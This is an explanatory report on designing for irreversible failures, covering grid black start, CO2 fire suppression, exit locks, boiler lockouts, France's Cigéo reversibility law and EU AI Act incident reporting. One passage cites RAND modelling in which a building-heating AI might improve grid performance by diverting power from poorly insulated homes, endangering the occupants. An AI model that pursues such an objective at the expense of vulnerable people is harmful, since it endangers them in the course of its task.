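Most large power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and control systems run on it. After a total blackout, operators begin with stations that can start by themselves, such as hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with their own batteries or diesel generators. This procedure is called black start:

1. A self-starting station energises a nearby line.
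2. The line supplies power to start a larger station.
3. Operators reconnect customers in small blocks, because adding too many at once would pull the frequency down again.
4. Once several separate areas, or islands, are running, operators match their frequency, voltage and timing and join them together.

A failure at any of these steps can black out an island and force its operators to start again. Operators can test whether one station starts without outside power, but they can't black out a whole country to rehearse the full procedure.

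In Iberia, some of the first black-start attempts failed and some lines repeatedly disconnected, according to Power Peak Digest. Eight electrical islands were running in Spain by 3:30 pm. Portugal had restored its transmission system by 12:22 am, almost 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain by 4 am, almost 15½ hours after it. UKERC reports that the last supplies returned after about 17 hours.

*Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), from ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, credits hydroelectric plants and connections to France and Morocco with helping the operators restore power. The lines to France had disconnected quickly enough to spare the rest of Europe, so the French grid was still working and could help.

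Texas could not have relied on its neighbours in the same way. Its links to other grids could carry only slightly more than 1,000 MW, and its power stations would have had to restart in the cold that had disabled many of them. Magness's estimate of weeks was never tested, but the Iberian restoration is weak evidence that Texas could have recovered in a day. A black-start plan makes a total blackout recoverable in principle, but enough stations must still start, with fuel and working communications, before the lack of power does permanent harm.

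### What grid organisations want from AI

Grid organisations mostly present AI as a way to advise grid operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes software that would give operators insights and recommendations at critical moments. ENTSO-E, in its 2025 response to a consultation on digitalisation, asked the European Commission to support the safe deployment of AI tools across the electricity system. ETIP SNET, a European platform for grid research, lists decision support and collaboration between people and AI among the uses of generative AI.

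The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is working with Amazon Web Services to test AI tools for fast-moving emergencies such as hurricanes and cyberattacks. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* quotes a researcher at the laboratory as wanting to "augment human oversight". Because language models can give false answers, the laboratory is interested in systems that combine machine learning with explicit knowledge of how electricity behaves.

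The US Department of Energy announced 278 AI research projects in July 2026, several of them on grid operation. POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports one argument for this work, from Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory. He said operators evaluate only a handful of the billions of plausible combinations of demand, generation and weather they face. Faster models could let them examine many more before anything goes wrong.

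Advice of this kind could have helped in Texas, where operators had an hour and a half between their first emergency declaration and the start of the nine-minute timers. In Spain the collapse took 24 seconds, which was too short for anyone to read and follow a recommendation. An AI adviser would have had to act earlier, perhaps by warning operators to connect more shunt reactors before 12:32, but nobody has shown that it would have given that warning.

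An AI system controlling equipment during the collapse would have had to act without human approval. Relays already do this, but each follows a fixed rule that engineers can study in advance. The Iberian blackout shows that even fixed rules can combine in ways engineers did not expect, and a learned controller would be even harder to check.

*AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, describes a related problem in a simulated grid with several operators. Overall performance began to decline as more operators used AI, and those without it struggled to understand and respond to the others' unexpected decisions. The simulation cannot show how often this would happen on a real grid, but it suggests that testing one AI system alone would not be enough.

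RAND also modelled AI that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings. In a simulated week of bitter cold in Europe, it more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. Larger reserves could let operators avoid cutting anyone off. But RAND warns that an AI system might also improve the grid's performance by diverting power from older, less efficient homes. Those homes usually lose heat fastest, so the people in them would have the least time before the cold became dangerous.

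## Building systems: gas fire suppression, locked doors and boilers

Cutting the power to a building changes what its safety equipment does. For example, magnetic door locks release and gas burners shut down. On 28 July 1998, workers at a US government laboratory in Idaho were shutting off power in an electrical building before maintenance. Seconds after they opened the last of eight circuit breakers, the fire-suppression system flooded the building with carbon dioxide without any alarm sounding, and one electrician died.

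### How the gas stops a fire and a person

Owners use carbon dioxide to put out fires in electrical rooms and ships' engine rooms because it doesn't conduct electricity and leaves nothing to clean up. In a total flooding system, cylinders release enough gas to fill the whole room. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) report *Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant* (2000), the gas works mainly by absorbing heat, which leaves the flame too cool to keep burning, and to a lesser extent by diluting the oxygen.

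Carbon dioxide fire suppression systems need at least 34% carbon dioxide in the air. Above 17%, people lose control of their movements, pass out and die within a minute of their first breath. Much of the harm comes from the carbon dioxide itself rather than from lack of oxygen, because air with 34% carbon dioxide would still contain about 14% oxygen. That is roughly equivalent to breathing at an altitude of 3,400 metres, where most people stay conscious.

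Collapse may still be reversible. According to safety guidance that the EPA reproduces, artificial respiration can revive people without permanent injury if rescuers get them out quickly. The rescuers need their own air supply, or they will collapse too.

The agency found records of 62 accidents, with 119 deaths and 152 injuries. Of these, 51 accidents and 72 deaths happened in 1975 or later. Of the 35 accidents it sorted by cause, 17 happened while people were maintaining the gas system or working near it, and only seven happened during a fire. The count of seven is probably too low because fire records rarely show whether the gas or the fire killed somebody. The review also left out discharges that hurt nobody. One aluminium company had about 600 discharges a year, so the deaths are a poor measure of the risk of any single discharge.

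Ships had more than their share of accidents, even though international rules forbid automatic release of the gas and the US Coast Guard requires a person to operate two separate controls for larger systems. Human control prevents a faulty detector from releasing the gas, but it did not prevent an accident on a US Navy supply ship, where a worker repairing a light lost his footing and stepped on the release valve. In Germany, many systems release gas automatically into occupied rooms, yet the EPA found only one accident there that did not happen during a fire. The EPA suggests that certified installers, independent approval and regular inspection may explain the difference. The German records may be incomplete, but the comparison suggests that installation and maintenance matter at least as much as who triggers the release.

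### The safeguards before a discharge

The first safeguard is to confirm that there is a fire. Designers often require two detectors on separate circuits to respond, so that one faulty detector can't release the gas. But the fire grows while the system waits for the second detector.

An alarm then sounds, and a time delay holds back the gas while people leave. Suppose people in the farthest corner of a room need 10 seconds to recognise the alarm and 30 seconds to walk out. A 22-second delay would release the gas while they were still inside, and a 60-second delay would leave a margin of 20 seconds.

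Systems that use gases less dangerous than carbon dioxide often have an abort switch near the exit, which stops the countdown for as long as someone holds the switch down. In a carbon dioxide system, such a switch would encourage a person to stay in a space that everyone needs to leave. The Idaho system had no way to abort a discharge once it began.

For maintenance, workers need a lockout valve, which physically closes the pipe between the cylinders and the room. It protects people from every cause of discharge, including causes nobody has thought of, but it leaves the room without automatic fire protection.

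### What went wrong in Idaho

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Type A Accident Investigation Board Report* (1998) describes a system with two delays. The control panel was supposed to sound an alarm and wait 30 seconds before opening the cylinders. A mechanical device in the pipework would then hold the gas for another 25 seconds.

Before the work began, an operator asked whether the crew should remove the electrical release devices from the cylinders. He was told that disabling the system at its control panel would prevent any discharge. But the release devices activated without a valid signal from the panel. The investigators suspected a brief electrical disturbance, although tests were still under way when they reported. Because the panel had not triggered the discharge, there was no alarm and no 30-second delay.

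The 25-second mechanical delay should still have allowed some warning. The original design included switches that would detect gas entering the pipes and sound the alarm, but the installers left them out in 1971, and the contractor left them out again during a 1997 upgrade. Workers heard a hiss and then a whoosh, and within seconds they couldn't see.

Eight of the 13 people inside escaped, and five collapsed. The site had moved its breathing apparatus to an emergency centre in 1993, partly to save money. The maintenance work had cut the power to that centre, and the backup generator could not start automatically. The garage door would not open and its manual chain was broken, so the emergency van could not leave. Colleagues held their breath and went in for the nearest victims. The van arrived 13 minutes after the discharge, and rescuers brought out the last two people nine minutes after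 that.

The U.S. Department of Energy concluded that physically isolating the gas could have prevented the accident. Crews had isolated it for similar work earlier that year by removing the release devices. Removing them again would have prevented this accident, but a lockable valve in the pipe would also have blocked gas released manually or by a mechanical fault.

### What the fire standard now requires

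The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) writes the main US standard for carbon dioxide fire suppression systems, NFPA 12. Since the 2005 edition, it has required sirens and time delays that run on gas pressure, according to AXA XL Risk Consulting's *Guidance for Carbon Dioxide Time Delays* (2020). The escaping gas sounds the siren and has to pass through the delay before it reaches the room, so both devices work without a signal from a control panel. Electronic alarms can supplement them but cannot replace them, because some systems had discharged independently of their panels.

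ORR Protection's *NFPA Standard #12 Upgrade* (2019), a contractor's bulletin, sets out the 2008 edition's requirements:

- New flooding systems may not go into normally occupied rooms, with a few exceptions. One covers electrical equipment above 400 volts if nobody has successfully tested another gas for the job.
- Owners must fit a lockout valve wherever a person could enter the protected space or gas could drift into an occupied one. An electrical disconnect switch is not an acceptable substitute.
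- Owners must hold practice evacuations to find out how long people need to leave.
- If a room still needs protection during a lockout, somebody has to keep watch with portable firefighting equipment.

Unusually, the standard also applied to existing systems, whose owners had until the end of 2008 to add the valves, delays and sirens. NFPA has revised the lockout and delay rules since 2008, so a designer would need to check the details in the latest edition, *Standard on Carbon Dioxide Extinguishing Systems* (2025).

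A closed lockout valve can become a latent failure if workers forget to reopen it, so the standard requires monitoring of the valve's position. It also requires a full discharge test. In its draft changes for the following edition, NFPA (2019) made clear that every installed system needs its own test, even if it is identical to one that passed. Under the draft guidance, cost and business interruption are not valid reasons to skip the test. T2 and Boeing had relied on tests that did not reach the dangerous conditions, but a full discharge test sends the real quantity of gas through the real pipes, after everyone has left.

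### When waiting is the dangerous choice

A controller that does nothing when unsure can still create risk by waiting. The rule seems sensible for carbon dioxide fire suppression, though, because no later command can remove the gas from somebody's lungs.

Fire engineers often assume that a fire's heat output grows with the square of the time since it started. A "fast" fire reaches about 1 megawatt in 150 seconds, and an "ultra-fast" one, such as burning solvent, does so in 75. Suppose that a system detects each fire at 170 kilowatts and then waits 55 seconds, the full delay intended in Idaho:

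| | At detection | After 55 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Fast fire | 170 kW | 620 kW |
| Ultra-fast fire | 170 kW | 1,350 kW |

The ultra-fast fire is eight times larger by the time the gas arrives. It may have spread to a room the system doesn't protect, or broken a window, which would let the gas escape.

The 2008 edition of NFPA 12 therefore let designers omit the delay if it would create an unacceptable risk to people or critical equipment. The system then had to be locked out whenever anyone was in the room. NFPA (2024) proposed a similar arrangement in a draft of its separate standard for less toxic gases, giving aerosol-filling rooms and automated paint booths as examples of places where a delay might be unsuitable.

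The system can release the gas immediately if the room is empty, but it can't do so automatically while anyone is inside, even if the fire destroys the equipment. The committee made that choice in advance, so no controller has to choose between saving a transformer and protecting a technician in the seconds after an alarm. This still depends on someone closing the valve before people enter.

### Locks that open without power

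Lock makers call an electric lock fail-safe if it unlocks when it loses power, and fail-secure if it stays locked. A magnetic lock is fail-safe because only an electric current holds the door shut. "Safe" here refers to the safety of people trying to get out, and a fail-safe lock on a medicine store would let thieves in during a power cut.

A fail-secure lock can still be suitable for an escape route. On many office doors, the electric part controls only the outside handle, and the inside handle always pulls back the latch mechanically, so during a power cut visitors can't enter but everyone inside can leave. Fire doors on staircases usually have to stay latched without power as well, because a door that swings open lets smoke into the stairs. These doors need to be unlocked but latched, so that people can open them and they close behind them.

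The International Building Code, the model for most American state and local building codes, generally requires that people be able to open an exit door from the inside without a key or special knowledge. If a sensor unlocks a magnetic lock as people approach, the door must also unlock when the sensor loses power. A nearby button must cut power to the lock for at least 30 seconds, independently of the other electronics, so that a crashed access-control computer can't keep the door locked. The door must also unlock when the fire alarm sounds and stay unlocked until somebody resets the alarm system.

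Shops and other owners object that thieves can use these exits too. The code allows a compromise called delayed egress. A person pushes on the door for up to three seconds, an alarm sounds, and the door opens within 15 seconds, or 30 if the local authority agrees. The code requires the push to start an "irreversible process". Once the countdown begins, it continues even if the person lets go, and a guard watching on camera cannot cancel it. Irreversibility protects people here, because a countdown that somebody could cancel would not guarantee an exit.

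Fifteen seconds can matter in a fire, so these locks must release immediately if the sprinklers or fire detectors operate, or if the power fails. The code also prohibits them in most places where crowds gather. The locks reduce the shop's stock losses, but they can still hold people for up to 15 seconds when they are escaping a danger that no detector has picked up, such as an attacker or a chemical leak.

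The history of locked exits explains why the code allows owners so little freedom. In 1911 a fire at the Triangle Waist Company in New York killed 146 people, many of them trapped behind an exit door. Witnesses said the owners kept it locked to prevent the theft of blouses, which were replaceable.

Hospitals and prisons have a harder conflict, because the lock may protect somebody's life. A patient with dementia could walk out into freezing weather, and somebody could carry a baby out of a maternity ward. For some of these wards, codes let the doors stay locked during a fire alarm if staff can unlock them at any time and the building has sprinklers and fire-resistant walls to protect people where they are. Prisoners also depend on guards to unlock their doors, so a guard's failure to act can be the irreversible step. About 360 people died in a fire at Comayagua prison in Honduras in February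 2012, many of them in cells that nobody unlocked.

### Boilers that restart and boilers that wait for a person

A heating boiler stops and starts many times a day. Its thermostat might turn the burner off at 80 °C and on again at 70 °C. These restarts are routine because the boiler stops for an expected reason and the controls check the flame each time.

Losing the flame is different, because gas may continue to flow without burning. Suppose a 1-megawatt burner uses 28 litres of natural gas per second and feeds a combustion chamber of 2.5 cubic metres. After three seconds without ignition, gas makes up about 3% of the chamber's contents. A second failed attempt raises the concentration to nearly 7%. Natural gas can explode in air above roughly 5%, so the spark on a third attempt could destroy the boiler.

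A burner control therefore closes the gas valves within a few seconds of losing the flame. Before another attempt to light the burner, a fan blows air through the chamber to clear it. If the air mixes well, four complete air changes leave about 2% of the original gas. Rules may allow small burners one automatic retry, but after that the control goes into lockout, a shutdown that lasts until a person resets it. On many controls, switching the power off and on does not clear the lockout.

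Grid operators can let a circuit breaker reclose automatically on an overhead line because most faults there clear by themselves. A burner fault is less likely to clear, and a failed ignition attempt can leave unburned fuel behind, so retrying automatically would be much more dangerous.

High-temperature limits usually latch for another reason, which is to reveal a hidden fault. If a boiler's thermostat sticks on, the water may keep heating until a separate limit, set at, say, 95 °C, shuts off the burner. If that limit reset itself, the burner would restart as soon as the water cooled. The boiler could run like this for months, and nobody would notice the stuck thermostat because the building would stay warm.

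American rules for steam boilers generally require two devices that cut off the fuel when the water is low, at least one of which must be reset by hand. The person who comes to reset it should not refill the boiler right away, because if the metal has overheated, cold water can turn to steam so fast that the boiler bursts. Quickly undoing the fault can therefore do more damage than the fault has done so far. The safe course is to leave the fuel off and let the boiler cool.

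Latching can cause harm in cold weather. Suppose a care home at 21 °C loses its heating when it is −10 °C outside, and the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature shrinks by about 63% every 40 hours. The rooms fall to 16 °C after about seven hours and to freezing after about 45, although pipes in the outside walls would freeze sooner. A technician who arrives within three hours probably prevents lasting harm. A gas explosion would leave no time to respond, so there is good reason to accept a cold building for a few hours. A home with no technician on call might need a second boiler.

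### What remote reset changes

Someone resetting a boiler on site can look at the flame through a window, check the water level and smell for gas. Someone resetting it from a phone sees only what the sensors report, and one of those sensors may have caused the shutdown.

Remote reset saves a trip when the cause was harmless, such as a brief drop in gas pressure. But a program that can send the reset command can send it repeatedly, which turns a latched shutdown back into an automatic restart. Some burner controls block further remote resets after five in 15 minutes. This limit prevents endless attempts, but it doesn't ensure that anybody has found the fault. A safer arrangement would allow remote reset only for faults that engineers have judged harmless in advance, and would require a site visit after low water or a loss of flame.

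### Why "do nothing" is not a safe default

The three systems give different results when a controller is unsure and leaves everything as it is:

| What the controller is unsure about | Result of doing nothing | What the rules generally require |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people have left a room protected by carbon dioxide | The fire grows | Alarm and delay, or a lockout before anyone enters |
| Whether anyone is approaching a magnetically locked exit, because the sensor has lost power | The door stays locked | Unlock the door |
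| Whether a burner is still alight | Unburnt gas flows in | Close the gas valves |

Doing nothing is the right choice only for the gas, and only while people might be inside. The controller has to act on the door and the burner because leaving them as they are could kill somebody.

A better rule is to choose in advance which loss to accept. The codes usually accept stolen goods, a cold building or burnt equipment to protect people's chance of escape. But there are exceptions. Delayed exits hold people for a few seconds to prevent theft, and a locked ward protects some patients by making it harder for everyone to leave.

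### What building software can override

A building management system is the software and controllers that run a building's heating, cooling and ventilation, and often its lighting. It can usually change temperature settings, fan speeds and schedules, and choose which boiler runs. It may also receive information from the fire alarm and the door locks.

Engineers commonly keep the most important protections outside the building management system. A boiler's temperature limit, low-water cutoff and flame control can each shut off the fuel directly. The burner runs only if these protections allow it and the management system also sends a "run" signal, so the software can stop the burner but can't run it after a limit has tripped. This works well for a boiler because stopping is usually safe. The same arrangement would be a mistake for a fan that keeps smoke out of an escape staircase, because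 a wrong "stop" command could kill people.

The International Building Code requires buildings with smoke-control systems to have a firefighters' panel whose commands take priority over every other control in the building. The panel must be able to override even devices that protect equipment, such as the sensor that stops a fan before its heating coil freezes. This lets a firefighter keep a staircase clear of smoke even if doing so ruins the coil.

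Some priorities exist only in software. BACnet, a widely used communication standard for building controls, has 16 priority levels for commands. The top two are for life safety, level 8 is for a human operator, and ordinary automatic programs use lower-priority levels. When commands conflict, the one with the highest priority takes effect. But on many installations, any device with permission to change a setting can choose its own priority level, so a badly configured program could issue an ordinary energy-saving command as a life-safety command. A learned controller for cooling or ventilation would need to be blocked from using the upper levels, with no way to remove the block, and it should not have access to the boiler's reset command.

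Hard-wired protections guard against faulty software only if the circuits work as people expect. In Idaho the crew trusted a setting on a control panel, but a circuit that the setting did not isolate released the gas. Engineers can check for this by testing each protection with the management system disconnected. The exit button should still release the door, and the burner should still shut down when its flame goes out.

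## Nuclear waste disposal: a law that requires decisions to stay reversible

The people who write building codes decide in advance which loss to accept. French legislators have tried to leave part of the decision about the country's most dangerous nuclear waste to future generations. The national waste agency, Andra, plans to put this waste in a repository called Cigéo, in a layer of clay 500 metres underground. The law requires that it remain possible to change course for at least 100 years.

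Cigéo would lie near the village of Bure in eastern France and hold about 83,000 cubic metres of waste. Such waste makes up about 3% of the volume of France's radioactive waste and more than 99% of its radioactivity, according to France's National Assembly. Remote-controlled machines would place the packages in tunnels called disposal cells. Once the repository was full, workers would fill and seal the tunnels, and the clay would contain the radioactivity without anyone looking after it, which engineers call passive safety.

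### Reversing a decision and retrieving a package

A 2006 law set the 100-year minimum. A 2016 law defined reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the repository in stages, or to reassess earlier choices and manage the waste differently. Under the text reviewed by the Conseil constitutionnel (2023), France's constitutional court, the licence must set the exact period of reversibility, and only a further law can authorise final closure. Opponents argued that a guarantee of only 100 years failed the generations after that, but the court upheld the law.

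Reversing a decision doesn't always mean retrieving waste. A government in 2060 might stop sending packages to Cigéo and leave those already underground where they are. The operator might also retrieve one damaged package, repair it and put it back without any change of policy.

The law promises much less about retrieving waste than the word "reversible" suggests. Global Chance (2024), a French group critical of the project, traces the idea to the early 1980s, when it meant that later generations could easily recover buried waste. *Avis n° 2025-AV-016 de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection* (ASNR, 2025), the nuclear safety authority's opinion on the project, quotes the current wording. Reversibility now rests on building in stages, an adaptable design and flexible operation. It also includes the possibility of retrieving packages, but only for a period consistent with the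 plan for operating and closing the repository.

During the 2016 debate, Senator Ronan Dantec warned that parliament might end up with a hazy definition of reversibility. Two members of parliament, Amblard and Salmon (2026), recall his warning in their evaluation of the project, *L'évaluation de la demande d'autorisation de création (DAC) de Cigéo*. They also cite a brochure in which Andra says that any retrieval must bring some advantage over leaving the waste in place, including for safety. They concede that some people will find this contrary to the spirit of the law.

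### How retrieval gets harder

The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body within the OECD, published a scale in 2011 that shows how access to the waste changes over a repository's life:

| Stage | Where the waste is | What it takes to get it back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In a store, before disposal | Ordinary handling equipment |
| 2 | In an open disposal cell | Running the emplacement process backward |
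| 3 | In a sealed cell | Removing the cell's seal first |
| 4 | In a sealed section of the repository | Digging out the access tunnels |
| 5 | In a closed repository | Digging new access from the surface |
| 6 | Underground in the distant future, in decayed packages | Mining the waste itself |

Retrieving the waste costs more at each stage of disposal, but keeping it safe depends less on people. Reversibility is a matter of degree, as in most engineering, and the operator gives it up in steps.

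The first packages would arrive at Cigéo around 2050 and most of the high-level waste from about 2080, with closure around 2150. If Andra kept to this schedule, a package placed in 2080 would be easily accessible for at most 70 years, and one placed in 2140 for at most ten. Sealing a package's cell early would shorten that period further. The 100-year minimum therefore applies to the repository as a whole, not to each package.

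Operators must also be able to remove the packages. The clay slowly squeezes the cells, so their metal linings must keep their shape for more than 100 years. ASNR reports that the first cement Andra proposed for the gap between lining and rock made the metal corrode at a significant rate. Andra is developing other mixtures, but ASNR still finds large uncertainties in the data. Corrosion and radiation can also release hydrogen, and Andra has yet to prove that it can prevent an explosion in a cell while closing it or retrieving packages from it.

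Andra plans retrieval tests during a pilot phase, which would include about five years of placing real waste underground. These tests could show that the machines work, but not that a package will slide out of a lining that has corroded for eighty years. Tests on artificially aged linings might help with that.

### The licence application in 2026

In January 2023 Andra applied for a licence to create the repository. In November 2025 ASNR concluded that the safety case was mature enough for this stage and that none of the open questions ruled out a licence. Several of these questions are substantial, though. Packages containing bitumen, which can burn, account for 18% of the total, and Andra hasn't completed the safety case for them in the most extreme fire scenarios. The design of the tunnel seals is still preliminary.

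A public inquiry ran from 18 May to 16 July 2026. Boursorama's *Déchets radioactifs* reports that a court in Nancy refused opponents' request to suspend it. They had made the request partly because they wanted 90 days instead of 45 to study more than 10,000 pages. Of the 3,166 contributions to the inquiry, 1,528 supported the project and 1,548 opposed it.

The inquiry commission nevertheless gave a favourable opinion, Boursorama's *Déchets nucléaires* (2026) reported on 14 September. According to La Gazette France's *Enquête publique Cigéo*, the commission attached two reservations: Andra should send parliament a review of reversibility every five years, and the pilot phase should take no more than 6,000 packages. The commission also recommended further work on long-term storage as an alternative. Anccli (2026), which represents local information committees at nuclear sites, wants the reviews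 to include regular checks of the evidence for reversibility and to involve the public.

The government has not yet issued the licence, which takes the form of a decree. La Gazette France expects it in 2027, while the Autorité environnementale, the state's environmental assessor, gave a date of 2028 in its December 2025 opinion. Andra hopes to start earthworks in 2028.

Révolution Énergétique's *Déchets nucléaires* reports that the reference cost is now €33.36 billion, about €8 billion more than the 2016 estimate, though part of the rise is due to inflation. Amblard and Salmon give €37 billion, the top of the range Andra published in 2025.

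### Asse II: retrieval that nobody planned

Germany is finding out how hard it is to retrieve nuclear waste when the original engineers didn't prepare for it. Between 1967 and 1978, operators put about 126,000 drums of low- and intermediate-level waste into Asse II, a former salt mine in Lower Saxony. They stacked some of the drums, but later they tipped many down a slope from loaders and covered them with salt. This was quicker and exposed workers to less radiation, but it left the drums in a heap.

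Salt water has been entering the mine since 1988, at roughly 12 cubic metres a day for much of that time, and the old chambers are deforming. In 2010 Germany's radiation-protection office concluded that it couldn't prove the waste would be safe if left there. A 2013 law requires the operator to retrieve the drums before closing the mine, unless retrieval would put workers or the public at unjustifiable risk.

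In its 2020 retrieval plan, the current operator, the federal company BGE, proposed to dig a new shaft, build a treatment plant and a storage facility, and start retrieving waste in 2033. It estimated the cost up to that date at about €3.35 billion, or some €27,000 per drum. Retrieval itself would take decades more, and BGE gave no reliable figure for its cost. BGE made these estimates before work on the shaft had begun, so they are more likely to rise than to fall.

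Some drums have probably corroded or broken, and some of the surrounding salt is contaminated, so BGE will have to bring up more material than its predecessors took down. Germany has no final repository ready for it. Under a 2017 law on choosing a site for high-level waste, the operator must be able to retrieve packages while the repository is open, and the design must allow them to be recovered for 500 years after it closes.

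A legal requirement of reversibility doesn't guarantee that waste will be retrieved. StocaMine, an underground store for toxic chemical waste in Alsace, opened in 1999 under French rules that required reversibility. It had taken in about 44,000 tonnes when a fire ended its operation in 2002. Workers removed a little over 2,000 tonnes, including most of the mercury. The state decided to seal in the rest, partly because the mine was closing in around the waste and making retrieval more dangerous. Although the store was legally reversible at the time of the fire, deciding how much to remove took more than a decade.

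### The economic case for waiting

Economists argue that it can be worth paying to keep a choice open, even for people who don't mind risk. If people expect to learn more later, an irreversible decision stops them from using what they learn. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry made it independently in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974). Economists call the value of being able to respond to new information option value, or sometimes quasi-option value.

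Suppose that sealing a small repository now would save 20 million euros in running costs, but there is a 10% chance that the repository contains a serious fault. Dealing with the fault would cost 500 million euros after sealing, but only 100 million if inspectors found it while the repository was still open.

| Choice | Saving (€m) | Expected cost of the fault (€m) | Total (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|
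| Seal now | 20 | 50 | −30 |
| Stay open, and find any fault | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Stay open, but learn nothing | 0 | 50 | −50 |

Keeping the repository open is 20 million better than sealing it, but only because the inspectors find the fault. If they learn nothing, they eventually seal the repository with the fault inside and have spent the 20 million for no benefit. An analyst who ignored the chance of learning something would compare −30 for sealing with −50 for staying open, and would seal at once. Henry argued that people who ignore future information in this way will make irreversible choices too often.

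In this example, keeping the repository open is worthwhile only if the inspectors have a better than even chance of finding the fault. Even with perfect inspection, the fault has to be more than 5% likely. A repository gains very little from being reversible if it has no sensors or inspections, or if nobody has the authority to act on the results. At Cigéo there is a good deal to learn before closure, including how fast the linings corrode and whether the seals work.

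The timing of the damage can also change the answer. If the fault would cause a loss of 500 million a century from now, an analyst who discounts future costs at 2% a year would count it as about 69 million today. Sealing now is then worth about +13 million and staying open about −1 million. Whether to discount a later generation's losses this heavily is an ethical question, and the French guarantee makes little economic sense unless those losses are given heavy weight.

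### The risks of staying open

Until it closes, the repository needs ventilation, maintenance and monitoring to stay safe. Amblard and Salmon report that experts generally regard this operating period, which could last 150 years, as the most dangerous part of the project. Retrieving packages would add hazards, because machines could drop or damage them. Jean-Paul Minon, a member of the commission that evaluates French waste research, told parliament that handling packages exposes people to radiation, so any retrieval needs a justification.

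Waiting also relies on people looking after the open repository for a century. Since 1926 France has been through a world war, an occupation and two new constitutions. In the example, a 5% chance that people would abandon the open repository, at a cost of 400 million, would cancel the advantage of waiting. ASNR wants Andra to study what would happen if people abandoned Cigéo while it was operating, and whether an early preventive closure could limit the damage, and Andra has agreed.

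Supporters of reversibility reply that the operator can seal full cells and leave the main tunnels accessible, which makes retrieval somewhat harder but increases passive safety. The Nuclear Energy Agency similarly accepts retrievability only if it doesn't compromise safety. This is reasonable, but somebody has to decide at each step whether the remaining chance of learning is worth the remaining risk. Without such decisions, a repository could stay open simply because no government wanted to pay for closing it or take the blame if it leaked.

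An accident in the United States gives some support both to closing a repository and to keeping it open. In February 2014 a drum burst in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a working repository in a salt formation in New Mexico. The burst exposed about 20 workers to small doses of radiation and stopped disposal for nearly three years. A closed repository would have had no workers nearby and no ventilation to carry the release to the surface. But because the site was open, investigators could trace the burst to an unsuitable absorbent packed with the waste. Operators then sealed off the areas that held similar drums.

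### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises a more general problem in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Because time runs one way, every decision is literally irreversible, even a decision to play tennis on Monday afternoon. A rule against irreversible decisions would therefore forbid everything. Precautions also have irreversible costs. If France spends money on ventilating tunnels for a century, it can't recover that money or spend it on something else.

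One reply is that assessing option value means comparing what people can still do after each choice, which doesn't require sorting choices into reversible and irreversible. Sealing an open repository next year would cost roughly the same as sealing it now, but reopening a sealed one might cost billions. Sunstein accepts this reasoning and argues that paying a premium to preserve flexibility can be sensible. He objects to treating irreversibility as a reason for precaution without asking how much is at stake.

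Another reply is to combine irreversibility with seriousness. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's 1992 conference on environment and development, applies to "threats of serious or irreversible damage". In such cases, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Requiring measures to be cost-effective answers part of Sunstein's complaint. However, the word "or", read literally, extends the principle to trivial losses that happen to be permanent, so a sensible reading would require irreversible damage to be substantial as well.

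Even then, the Rio wording doesn't settle what to do with nuclear waste. Opponents of Cigéo can ask for more time because a leaking repository might do damage. Its supporters can argue that remaining doubts about the clay are no reason to delay, since the alternative is to leave the waste in surface stores that somebody must guard and rebuild for thousands of years. The inquiry commission's advice to keep studying long-term storage is useful to both sides, because the right to retrieve waste is of little use if there is nowhere safer to put it.

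## The EU AI Act: irreversible disruption as a threshold for reporting

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires the company behind an AI system to report a disruption to power, water or another essential service within two days if the disruption is both serious and irreversible. If the service comes back, the company may have longer, or may not have to report at all. The two-day test is narrower than the Rio Declaration's, which covers damage that is either serious or irreversible.

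### Where the Act mentions reversibility

The two-day rule applies to "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's introduction gives fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example of a safety component. It is less clear whether a program that runs a data centre's cooling to save energy would count as one.

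Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of several kinds of harm. Article 73, in the text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, sets the deadlines for reporting them:

| Harm | Latest report after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|
| "Serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
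| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if widespread |

The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must make the report. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

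It seems odd that the deadline for reporting a wrecked substation is shorter than the one for reporting a death. The European Commission describes the duty to report partly as an early-warning system. Early warning is useful because a software fault that wrecked one substation may be present in many others, but the same is true of a fault that killed somebody, or one that operators corrected just before it did any damage.

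Reversibility also affects which systems count as high-risk. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list in Annex III, within the eight areas it already covers. Under Article 7(2), the Commission must consider, among other things, how easily people could correct or reverse a system's outcome with the technical means available. An outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible, so even a headache that lasts a few hours would not qualify. This test is stricter than the one in Article 3(49), under which a national blackout that ends the next morning is probably reversible.

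Article 14 is closer to the engineering idea of a recoverable failure. It requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override or reverse its output and stop it in a safe state. However, a staircase's smoke-control fan cannot be safely turned off during a fire.

### Where the phrase came from

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published definitions of AI incidents in 2024. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* reproduces them in a footnote. The OECD has three levels:

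- An **AI hazard** is an event that could lead to harm.
- An **AI incident** leads to harm, which includes any disruption of critical infrastructure.
- A **serious AI incident** includes a disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is "serious and irreversible".

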